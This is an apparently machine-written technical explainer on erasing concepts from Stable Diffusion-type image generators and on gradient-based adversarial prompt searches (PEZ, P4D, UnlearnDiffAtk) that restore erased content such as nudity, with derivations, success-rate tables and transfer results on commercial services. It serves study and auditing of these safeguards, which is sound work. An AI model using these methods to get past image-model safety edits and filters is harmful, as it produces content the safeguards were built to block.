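# Adversarial prompts that restore erased concepts in image generators, and the erasure methods built to resist them

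## How a concept is erased from an image generator

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or the process that samples from it, so that it no longer produces a chosen style, object, identity or kind of content, called the target concept. The generator is called the original model before the change and the erased model after it. Some researchers call the practice "concept unlearning", which is easily confused with machine unlearning. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, for instance to comply with privacy law, from concept erasure, which suppresses a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, that the model may have learned from any number of images.

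The best-known erasure methods date from 2023. Three of them, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), concept ablation and Unified Concept Editing (UCE), are still used as baselines in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Within months, researchers found attacks that make an erased model draw what its developers had removed. These attacks are possible because of how a prompt steers an image model and what the erasing step changes.

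### From prompt to image

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose weights anyone can download. These are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed by earlier diffusion models, which worked directly on pixels. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe three components. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding. This encoder typically comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to place images and matching texts close together in one space. A denoising network, the U-Net, generates the image in latent form.

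To train the U-Net, developers take the latent of a training image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and adjust the weights $\theta$ until the network estimates that noise well:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noised latent at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding of the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ is the noise prediction. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a portion of it, often about fifty times, until a clean latent remains. The autoencoder then decodes this latent into an image.

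The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, two matrices turn the embedding $c_i$ of every word into a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. Each region of the partly denoised image supplies a query. The layer compares that query with all the keys, converts the similarity scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. Many erasure methods edit $W_k$ and $W_v$ because the whole text passes through them.

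Samplers then exaggerate the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. At each step they compute the noise prediction twice, with the prompt and without it, and extrapolate:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\bigr)$$

The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, which is larger than 1, amplifies it. When the prompt names the target concept, this difference is the concept direction. Newer flow-matching models predict a velocity instead of noise, but similar arithmetic works for them. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline method that applies an adapted form of the ESD loss (derived below) to velocity predictions.

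### Why developers edit the trained model

Developers can keep content out of generated images without editing the model's weights. Some of these alternatives take less work than editing, and others seem more thorough. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter that censored unsafe images after generation, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public. Users can also disable guards that act during sampling if they run the sampling code themselves.

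Retraining on cleaned data leaves no safeguard for a user to switch off, but it takes a lot of computation and works less well than one might expect. The standard example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed explicit images from the training data and spent 150,000 GPU-hours training the new model. Users reported that its pictures were worse in general. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran version 2.0 on 4,703 test prompts, and a nudity detector flagged 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. On the same test, the detector flagged 134 images from a version 1.4 model that the team had edited with its own method, ESD, in 1,000 small training steps.

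### The training target of Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD starts from a statement about probabilities. The erased model, with weights $\theta$, should produce an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, associates that image with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule lets us replace $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$ removes $P(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves

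$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\bigr)$$

In a diffusion model, a noise prediction equals such a gradient up to a factor that depends only on the step $t$. The factor is the same in every term, so it cancels, and the gradients turn into noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\bigr)$$

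This target is the unconditional prediction minus a multiple of the concept direction, which is guidance with the sign reversed. Training needs no external images. The model being trained generates a partly denoised latent for the target prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model computes the two predictions on the right side of the equation. The loss is the squared distance between the new model's prediction for $c$ and this target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out the loss in full.

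To illustrate with a single number in place of the latent, suppose the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh". The concept direction is 0.6, and with $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Guidance magnifies the change. At a scale of 7.5, which Gandikota and colleagues use in their image-quality tests, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7. After erasure it is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.6) = −4.3, provided that the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, which the loss does not enforce. The prompt then steers the image away from Van Gogh's style about as strongly as it used to steer towards it.

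The choice of weights to train also affects the result. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the wording of the prompt; the paper recommends it for artists' styles. ESD-u changes all the other U-Net layers and acts more globally. Using it to erase Van Gogh's style also removed features of that style from images in other painters' styles. A larger $\eta$ likewise erases more of the concept but does more damage to unrelated images. For nudity, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases erased from 83% to 92%, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary object images grew from 7% to 34%.

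### What the loss leaves open

The derivation begins with $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of an image under the erased model however the image is produced, but the loss applies the result only to the prediction for $c$, the prompt used in training. Suppose another embedding $c'$ also gave 0.8 in the original model. The loss has no term for $c'$, so the edited model may still predict 0.8 for it. Guidance would then still yield 4.7, and the sampler would generate the Van Gogh as before.

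Prompts share the model's weights, so in practice an edit also spreads to close variants of the training prompt. How far it spreads has to be measured, and *CRCE* (2025) lists ESD's failure to account for related concepts among the method's main limitations. Erasure can be incomplete even for the concept's plain name, without an adversarial prompt. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images of "church" and had an image classifier label them. The classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's images and in 54.2% after ESD-u, which had often removed the crosses but left the building.

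A concept can also survive erasure because the text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for one word carries traces of its neighbours. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by replacing the vector for "puppy" in an encoded prompt with the vector for the marker that ends the prompt. The model still drew a puppy. An edit that changes only the target word's vector therefore leaves much of the concept in the prompt's other vectors.

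### Substitution and direct edits of the weights

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what should appear instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as ESD, describes concept ablation, which specifies a substitute, or anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or a generic painting for a Van Gogh. The developer generates images from anchor prompts, adds noise to them, and trains the model so that its noise prediction for the target prompt matches its prediction for the anchor prompt. In the one-number example, if the model predicts 0.3 for "a painting", it is trained to predict 0.3 for the Van Gogh prompt too, and the guided prediction falls from 4.7 to 0.95 rather than to −4.3. An edit takes around five minutes.

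Kumari and colleagues reported that after they ablated Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture, so they had to ablate that phrase separately. When they trained only the text embedding, small spelling mistakes in the prompt brought the target back. Training the cross-attention weights made the erasure more robust to misspelling.

UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispenses with training. It treats each key or value matrix as a table that maps word embeddings to outputs, and solves for the new matrix $W$ directly. Let $E$ be the set of embeddings to erase, each with a desired new output $v_i^*$ (the old output for "art", say), and $P$ the set of embeddings to preserve:

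$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is a formula:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space. The version of the loss in *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes an extra term that guarantees the inverse exists. The edit takes less than a minute, and in the UCE team's own test it erased objects far better than ESD-u did. After the edit, the classifier found a church in 8.4% of images.

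Such an edit can change the output for a target phrase while leaving another embedding able to produce the old output. In a small example, each embedding has two numbers, and the matrix $W^{\text{old}} = (0.8,\ 0.3)$ produces a single output. The target phrase has the embedding (1, 0) and gives 0.8; a word to preserve has (0, 1) and gives 0.3. If the desired new output for the target is 0.2, the formula returns $W = (0.2,\ 0.3)$, which meets both requirements exactly. Yet the embedding (1, 2) now gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the old output of the target phrase, and the layers that turn 0.8 into a picture are unchanged. A real U-Net has many such matrices, and one embedding would have to work for all of them at once, so this example alone proves nothing about Stable Diffusion. But *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes a corresponding experiment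 in which a newly learned word embedding brought back identities that UCE had erased.

MACE builds on the closed-form edit and tries to stop the concept from leaking through neighbouring words. It first solves a least-squares problem, much like UCE's, to bring the keys and values of the words around the target phrase close to what they would be if the prompt contained a generic term instead. Then, for each concept, it trains a low-rank correction to the matrices, known as a LoRA, which suppresses attention to the target word in the parts of the image where the concept appears. This training concentrates on the later denoising steps, because the early steps form only a generic face, and changing them would harm images of everyone who shares the target's first name. A final least-squares step merges the LoRAs into one set of weights. In a test with 100 celebrities to erase, a face recogniser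 identified 96.48% of them in the original model's images, 67.79% after the first step alone, and 4.31% after the full procedure. MACE needs a separate training run for each concept, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that it does not transfer to autoregressive image models.

Lu and colleagues also tested the older methods by erasing ten everyday object classes, one at a time, and classifying the generated images with CLIP. The figures below are average percentages.

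| Model | Erased class, prompted by name | Erased class, prompted by synonym | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 |
| Concept ablation | 98.34 | 83.38 | 98.56 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 31.61 | 97.32 |
| ESD-u | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 |

UCE erased a class better than ESD-u when the prompt used the class's name and worse when it used a synonym, as one would expect of an edit tied to particular embeddings. ESD-u's wider reach came with damage to the other classes. Concept ablation hardly erased these objects, although its paper had reported success with specific characters and styles. The MACE team ran this comparison, and its own method did best.

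### Measuring what survives the edit

Retention is how well the erased model still produces everything other than the target concept, and papers mostly report it with two numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares generated images with real photographs. A standard image-recognition network converts both sets into feature vectors, and FID measures how far apart their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ lie:

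$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, often multiplied by 100, and higher is better. Researchers commonly compute both measures on images generated from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.

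CLIP scores are comparable only within a paper, since the ESD paper gives unedited Stable Diffusion a score of 0.1592 and the UCE paper gives it 31.32. For FID, large changes are meaningful but small ones mean little. ESD-u improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68, and Lu and colleagues, who saw similar drift in both directions, check only whether the values stay in a reasonable range. UCE kept FID at 15.09 with 100 artists erased, but with 500 it rose to 72.40. The MACE team measured 77.72 for UCE at only 100 artists, most likely because their experiment had a retention group of 100, while the preserve list in the UCE paper held 900 other artists.

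Scores averaged over everyday captions can also hide damage to particular concepts, so many papers separately test concepts that weren't erased. For example, erasing "French horn" with ESD-u cut the classifier's accuracy on the nine other test classes from 75.8% to 49.4%.

### What an attacker may hold

How well an erasure resists attack depends on what the attacker can access. At minimum, as with a hosted service, the attacker can send prompts and see the resulting images. Many such attackers also have the text encoder, because CLIP is public and most erasure methods don't change it. They can then compute on their own machines which prompts have embeddings close to that of the target concept.

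Someone with the full weights of the erased model can do much more. They can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the prompt would alter the noise prediction, and use them to guide the search for a prompt instead of guessing. Attacks with access to the weights and gradients are called white-box attacks, and those without it are called black-box attacks. Whoever runs the model also controls its other inputs. They can feed the U-Net an embedding that no sentence produces, like (1, 2) in the example above, instead of typing a prompt, or they can choose the starting noise rather than draw it at random. They can also train the weights further on pictures of the target concept until it returns, which researchers call relearning.

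The founding papers disagreed about whether users could get around erasure. Gandikota and colleagues wrote of ESD that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Kumari and colleagues conceded that a user with the weights could re-introduce an ablated concept, and that a user without them might still find a prompt that restores it through repeated optimisation. The question is a little artificial for Stable Diffusion 1.4, since anyone can download the original model, but the experiments matter for a developer who releases only the erased version.

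The usual yardstick for all these attacks is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define it for a finite set $A$ of adversarial prompts as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p \in A} D\bigl(f(p)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $f(p)$ is the image that the erased model generates for prompt $p$, and the detector $D$ returns 1 if it finds the target concept in the image and 0 if not. For attacks on embeddings or starting noise, the sum runs over attempts instead of prompts. An ASR of 30% thus means that the detector found the concept in three images out of ten, and the figure inherits the detector's mistakes as well as the limits of the search that produced the prompts. A low value shows that one search method failed to find an attack. Mansi and colleagues point out that prompts which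 passed as safe under one search have repeatedly fallen to another.

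## Searching for prompts with the erased model's gradients

The erased model's gradients give an attacker a lot of guidance in the search for a prompt, but they are hard to apply to text. A prompt consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that the text encoder recognises, and the encoder looks up one fixed vector for each. Moving a token's vector slightly in the direction given by the gradient may lead to a point that matches no token, so the attacker cannot enter the result as text.

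Trying every prompt is also infeasible. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which makes more than a hundred trillion possible three-token sequences, and testing each one requires running the image model.

### From embeddings back to tokens

A hard prompt is made of real tokens, while a soft prompt is a list of freely chosen vectors. Soft prompts are easy to optimise because gradient descent applies to them directly. One way to get a hard prompt is therefore to train a soft prompt and then replace each vector with that of the nearest token. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this final rounding badly damaged a well-trained prompt. Rounding after every step is another option, but the search may stall because rounding undoes any step too short to pass the midpoint between two tokens.

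The algorithm that Wen and colleagues propose, PEZ, keeps a soft prompt $P$ in memory but evaluates only hard prompts. Each step projects $P$ to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at that hard prompt, and applies the gradient to the soft one:

$$P' = \operatorname{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$$

Here $E$ is the table of all token vectors and $\gamma$ is the step size. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) classes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent, the standard way to optimise under a constraint. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of a prompt that must end up discrete. This technique comes from networks with binary weights, whose developers also found it useful to keep a continuous copy of the weights.

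For example, suppose two tokens sit at 0 and 1 and the loss is $(p-1)^2$, so the token at 1 is the right answer. The search starts at 0, where the gradient is −2, and a step size of 0.1 takes it to 0.2. An algorithm that keeps only the rounded value returns to 0 after every step and never reaches 1. PEZ keeps the unrounded 0.2 and continues from there, still using the gradient at token 0, so the next two steps take it to 0.4 and 0.6. The nearest token is now 1, where the gradient is zero, so the search stops.

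Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to recover a text description from a picture by maximising the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the text and the image. Its prompts mix real words with gibberish and sometimes emoji, yet Stable Diffusion draws recognisably similar pictures from them. Soft prompts trained for the same purpose did much worse in Stable Diffusion, even though it shared a text encoder with the CLIP model used to train them. Anyone can also paste a hard prompt into a text box. The team demonstrated the risk on Midjourney, a commercial image service that had banned the word "Afghan" to stop users from copying a famous photograph. PEZ found a prompt without that word that reproduced the photograph.

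### Matching the original model's prediction

*Prompting4Debugging*, or P4D (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), applies these techniques to models with safety mechanisms. It uses both the protected model under test and an unprotected one, such as the original Stable Diffusion.

1. The unprotected model draws an image from a prompt $c$ that produces the target concept.
2. The autoencoder compresses this image into a latent, and the program mixes in noise for a randomly chosen denoising step $t$, which gives $z_t$.
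3. The unprotected model predicts the noise in $z_t$ from the prompt $c$, and the protected model predicts it from a candidate prompt $c'$.
4. PEZ adjusts the tokens of $c'$ to bring the two predictions closer together, and the search returns to the second step.

With $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the erased ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c', t) \rVert^2$$

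and both sets of weights stay fixed. In the earlier one-number illustration of ESD, the original model predicted 0.8 for the Van Gogh prompt and training pushed the erased model's prediction for that same prompt to −0.4. P4D looks for some other prompt at which the erased model still predicts 0.8. If the predictions agreed at every step, two samplers that started from the same noise would produce the same picture.

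Chin and colleagues tried two forms of the search. One builds a new prompt from scratch, and the other inserts new tokens at intervals in the original prompt, which keeps the result more readable. They tested the search against ESD, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at two strengths. Negative prompts and SLD steer the sampling away from unwanted content without changing the weights. Most of the test prompts came from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to draw inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion. The team kept a prompt only if the unprotected model produced the target content from it and the protected model did not in three attempts. An attack counted as a success if a detector found the content in any of three new images. The table shows success rates in per cent. "Random insertion" means that the added tokens were random rather than optimised.

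| Protected model and target | Prompts kept | Random insertion | P4D, new prompt | P4D, insertion | Either P4D search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 361 | 14.13 | 50.65 | 47.19 | 66.58 |
| SLD-Max, nudity | 204 | 22.94 | 25.67 | 38.69 | 52.66 |
| SLD-Strong, nudity | 112 | 23.12 | 34.03 | 37.84 | 55.29 |
| Negative prompt, nudity | 209 | 18.24 | 25.44 | 20.36 | 40.98 |
| SLD-Max, all of I2P | 1,667 | 18.93 | 22.05 | 25.54 | 40.93 |
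| ESD, car | 91 | 22.71 | 40.42 | 34.87 | 56.64 |
| ESD, French horn | 200 | 18.85 | 62.62 | 29.50 | 72.74 |

The paper is best known for finding that around half of the I2P prompts that safety mechanisms had handled can be made to get past them. That figure comes from the last column, which pools two searches and so gives the attacker two prompts and six images per case. A single search mostly succeeded in a quarter to a half of the cases. The 200 cases in the French horn row are also less varied than their number suggests, because they all use one prompt with different starting noise.

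The result is otherwise solid. People checked the images that the detectors had flagged and, for nudity in ESD, rejected only 5 to 7% of P4D's images. The prompts also worked with different starting noise. The search for each prompt used one fixed random seed, but when Chin and colleagues tried ten other seeds per prompt, an average of more than seven still produced the content in ESD and more than nine in SLD.

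They also found that a safety mechanism can make the search miss weaknesses. SLD and negative prompts add text to every computation, which distorts the gradients that P4D follows. When the team switched the mechanism off during the search and back on for the test, the success rate of newly written prompts against SLD-Max rose from 25.67% to 40.98%. The protected model was the same in both tests, so an auditor who had searched only with the mechanism on would have considerably overestimated its safety.

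The soft-prompt baselines succeeded against ESD for nudity in only 13 to 28% of cases, even though soft prompts need no projection to real tokens. Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt can't have a higher loss than the best hard one. The low success rate must therefore be due to the search or to how poorly the loss predicts the final image, and is weak evidence about what embeddings can make an erased model generate.

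Another baseline used a single reference image and only the protected model, adjusting the prompt until the model correctly predicted the noise added to the image. Against ESD, it succeeded in 26.59% of cases, compared with 50.65% for P4D's newly written prompts. Chin and colleagues concluded that using both models makes the search more effective. At about the same time, another team built its attack on essentially the same simpler target as this baseline and reached the opposite conclusion.

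### One image in place of the second model

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, call their attack UnlearnDiffAtk. Its derivation starts from the observation that an image generator can also classify images. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed how. Take an image $x$, mix in known noise, and measure how badly the model predicts that noise when given the text $c$:

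$$L_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

A diffusion model can't practically compute the exact probability of an image given a text. But this error, with its sign reversed, approximates a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, up to a constant that is the same for every text. A caption that fits the picture helps the model to separate picture from noise, so it gives a low error. Bayes' rule, with all captions equally likely beforehand, turns the errors into the probability that caption $c_i$ is the right one:

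$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{-L_\theta(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-L_\theta(c_j)}}$$

With no training for the task, Stable Diffusion 2.0 classified the animals in a standard collection of pet photographs with 87.3% accuracy.

To turn the classifier into an attack, fix an image $x$ that shows the target concept, take the erased model, and look for the prompt $c'$ that this model would consider the best caption. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-L_\theta(c')}$ gives

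$$p_\theta(c' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_\theta(c')}\sum_j e^{-L_\theta(c_j)}}$$

where the sum now runs over the competing captions only. Those captions don't change during the search, so their sum is a constant, and the probability is highest where $L_\theta(c')$ is lowest. The whole problem reduces to

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c', t)\rVert^2$$

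Zhang and colleagues derive this formula from an upper bound, which they claim is tight with only two classes. The factorisation above suggests that the bound is unnecessary for any number of classes, as long as the competing captions stay fixed.

The formula is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but the attacker uses it to adjust the caption instead of the weights. Li and colleagues had already suggested this kind of gradient search at the end of their paper, as a way to speed up classification with many classes.

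This loss differs from P4D's only in its target. P4D needs the original model to compute $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t)$, an estimate of the noise in the latent. This loss instead uses the noise itself, which the attacker added and therefore knows exactly. The original model also gave P4D information about what the concept looks like, but a picture of the concept can provide that too.

The picture can come from the original model, another model or the internet. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that the erased models were derived from. When they used images from version 2.1 instead, the success rate against ESD went from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches. Pictures from the internet also worked in the examples they show.

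### Scoring candidate tokens

Suppose a developer has erased "church" and the auditor has one photograph of a church. As before, a single number represents the latent, and all the values are invented. The auditor makes two noisy copies of the photograph, adding noise of 0.80 to the first and −0.50 to the second. The auditor then runs the erased model on both copies with each of four candidate words as the prompt, and records the noise it predicts. For comparison, the original model with the prompt "church" predicts 0.70 and −0.45.

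| Candidate | Prediction, first copy | Prediction, second copy | Mean squared error against the true noise | Mean squared distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.225 | 0.156 |
| banana | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.325 | 0.241 |
| stone | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.145 | 0.091 |
| steeple | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.085 | 0.046 |

UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the fourth column and P4D the fifth. Both columns are lowest for "steeple". They rank all four words in the same order because the original model's predictions are close to the true noise. The classifier formula converts the errors into probabilities of 28% for "steeple", 26% for "stone", 24% for "church" and 22% for "banana". The erasure has worked on the word "church", which now fits the photograph less well than "stone" does, but the related word "steeple" still fits it better than either.

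The comparison is fair only because every word is tested on the same two copies. If the auditor had tested "steeple" on the first copy alone (error 0.16) and "church" on the second alone (error 0.09), "church" would have looked better. Li and colleagues found that in real models the error varies widely from one noise sample to the next, while the difference in error between two prompts is much steadier.

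When an attack must choose several tokens at once, there are too many combinations to score, so the gradient has to narrow the search. UnlearnDiffAtk borrows its approach from *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), an attack on text classifiers. TextGrad gives each position in the text a list of candidate tokens, with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to one. To evaluate the loss, it draws tokens at random according to these weights. The gradient then shifts weight towards tokens that would lower the loss, and a projection makes the weights sum to one again. In the example, all four words might start at 0.25, and "steeple" might reach 0.7 after some steps. TextGrad stores its progress as these weights, rather than as a position between tokens as PEZ does. Zhang and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk's mapping from embeddings to text as similar to TextGrad's. Their attack adds a few tokens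 in front of the original prompt and leaves the prompt itself unchanged.

A low error shows that the prompt helps the model remove noise from an image in which a church is already partly visible. A user's sampler starts from pure noise, so the same prompt may still fail to produce a church. The attack therefore ends by generating an image from the finished prompt and running a detector on it.

### Results by erased model

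Zhang and colleagues attacked ESD, concept ablation, UCE and Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method from 2023. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The nudity test used 142 prompts from I2P, with NudeNet as the detector. The Van Gogh test and each object test used 50 prompts, and an image counted as a success only if the classifier's top prediction was the erased style or object.

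| Target | Erased model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 20.42 | 69.71 | 76.05 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Van Gogh | Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 54 | 56 |
| Van Gogh | Concept ablation | 12 | 68 | 77 |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 62 | 98 | 94 |
| Church | ESD | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Church | Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 98 | 96 |
| Parachute | ESD | 4 | 48 | 54 |
| Parachute | Forget-Me-Not | 46 | 100 | 100 |
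| Tench (a fish) | ESD | 2 | 28 | 36 |
| Tench (a fish) | Forget-Me-Not | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2 | 20 | 24 |
| Garbage truck | Forget-Me-Not | 40 | 98 | 98 |

The no-attack column shows how much of each success rate is due to the attack. UCE's 94% overstates the attack's effect, because the classifier already recognised Van Gogh in 62% of UCE's images without an attack, so the edit had done little in the first place. Forget-Me-Not likewise failed to erase objects in 40 to 52% of the unmodified prompts. The ESD results are more telling, because ESD blocked nearly all the plain prompts for garbage trucks, tenches and parachutes, and adding a few tokens made between a quarter and a half of them work again.

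The nudity figures include 29 of 142 prompts on which ESD failed without any attack. Of the remaining 113, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 79 (70%) and P4D on 70 (62%). These are the percentages to compare with the 47 to 51% that Chin and colleagues measured for their own attack on ESD. The two teams used different selections of prompts and different searches, so the gap is not very surprising.

The rates for Van Gogh depend heavily on how strictly the classifier's results are counted. If an image counts whenever the classifier ranks Van Gogh in the top three of 129 style classes, the rates for ESD become 16% with no attack, 78% with P4D and 76% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang and colleagues prefer this looser count because some images looked like Van Gogh's work to them even though the classifier ranked another style first.

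The UnlearnDiffAtk paper reports that its attack beats P4D in most cases, but the margins are thin. The tests used 50 prompts, and most of the differences in the table amount to four prompts (eight percentage points) or fewer. The 77% for concept ablation can't be exactly right, since no whole number of successes out of 50 gives it. The saving in time is clearer. UnlearnDiffAtk took 26 to 39 minutes per prompt on one graphics card, about a quarter less than P4D's 35 to 51, as one would expect when there is one model to run instead of two. These results at least show that an attacker can give up the original model without losing effectiveness. The similar baseline in Chin and colleagues' tests may have done poorly because of how its search was set up, for example whether the original prompt stayed in place.

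In the paper's appendix, random tokens, given as many tries as the optimiser had steps, raised the success rate for nudity against ESD from 20.42% to 57.75%. They achieved two thirds of the attack's gain over the plain prompts without using any gradient. The original prompts still describe the content at length, and ESD's suppression seems so fragile that almost any change to the wording can undo it. The random control covers only this task, so it is unclear whether gradients contribute more for a tench or a church, where the erasure held better against plain prompts.

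### Why search for a prompt with the weights in hand

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are unconvincing as models of what a real adversary would do. Anyone running P4D already has the original model, which generates the target concept on request. UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model's weights, but anyone who has those could also restore the concept with a learned embedding or further training. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) describes UnlearnDiffAtk as relying on "privileged access to the victim model", which its own attack does not need.

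These attacks make much more sense as a developer's audit. Before release, a developer has both models and wants to know whether someone who can only type prompts might get the concept back. The gradients let the developer search for such prompts far more efficiently than users could, and a prompt that works proves that the erasure is incomplete. Chin and colleagues present P4D as this kind of debugging tool. In a small trial, they added the prompts P4D had found to the model's negative prompt and ran the search again. The success rate fell from 25.44% to 19.62% for newly written prompts and from 20.36% to 10.05% for inserted tokens. Both attacks are still used for auditing. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026) reports them as its two white-box tests of a new erasure method.

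The other reply to the objection is that a prompt is text, so one person with the weights can find it and thousands without them can use it, provided that it also works on the model they have. Chin and colleagues tested prompts found on one protected model against the others. Newly written prompts that broke ESD also broke SLD in 95 to 97% of cases and the negative-prompt model in 62%. Prompts found on SLD broke ESD in only 18 to 19% of cases.

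The high figures probably overstate how well the prompts transfer. Without an attack, ESD had handled 361 of the same nudity prompts, SLD-Max 204 and SLD-Strong 112, so SLD was already failing on many of them. Zhang and colleagues' results on Forget-Me-Not may also overstate transfer, because that method often fails without an attack. Prompts from ESD succeeded on it in 82% of cases, and P4D's prompts in 84%. The rates dropped to 39% and 41% on a Forget-Me-Not model built on Stable Diffusion 2.0.

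Chin and colleagues also took the prompts that had broken all four of their protected models and tried them on systems whose internals they could not access. The prompts produced nudity in 56.14% of cases on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. The prompts combined the original wording with inserted tokens, and the team gives no rate for the original wording alone, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed. Still, the results show that prompts found on one model can work on others, and that a well-guarded service stops most of them.

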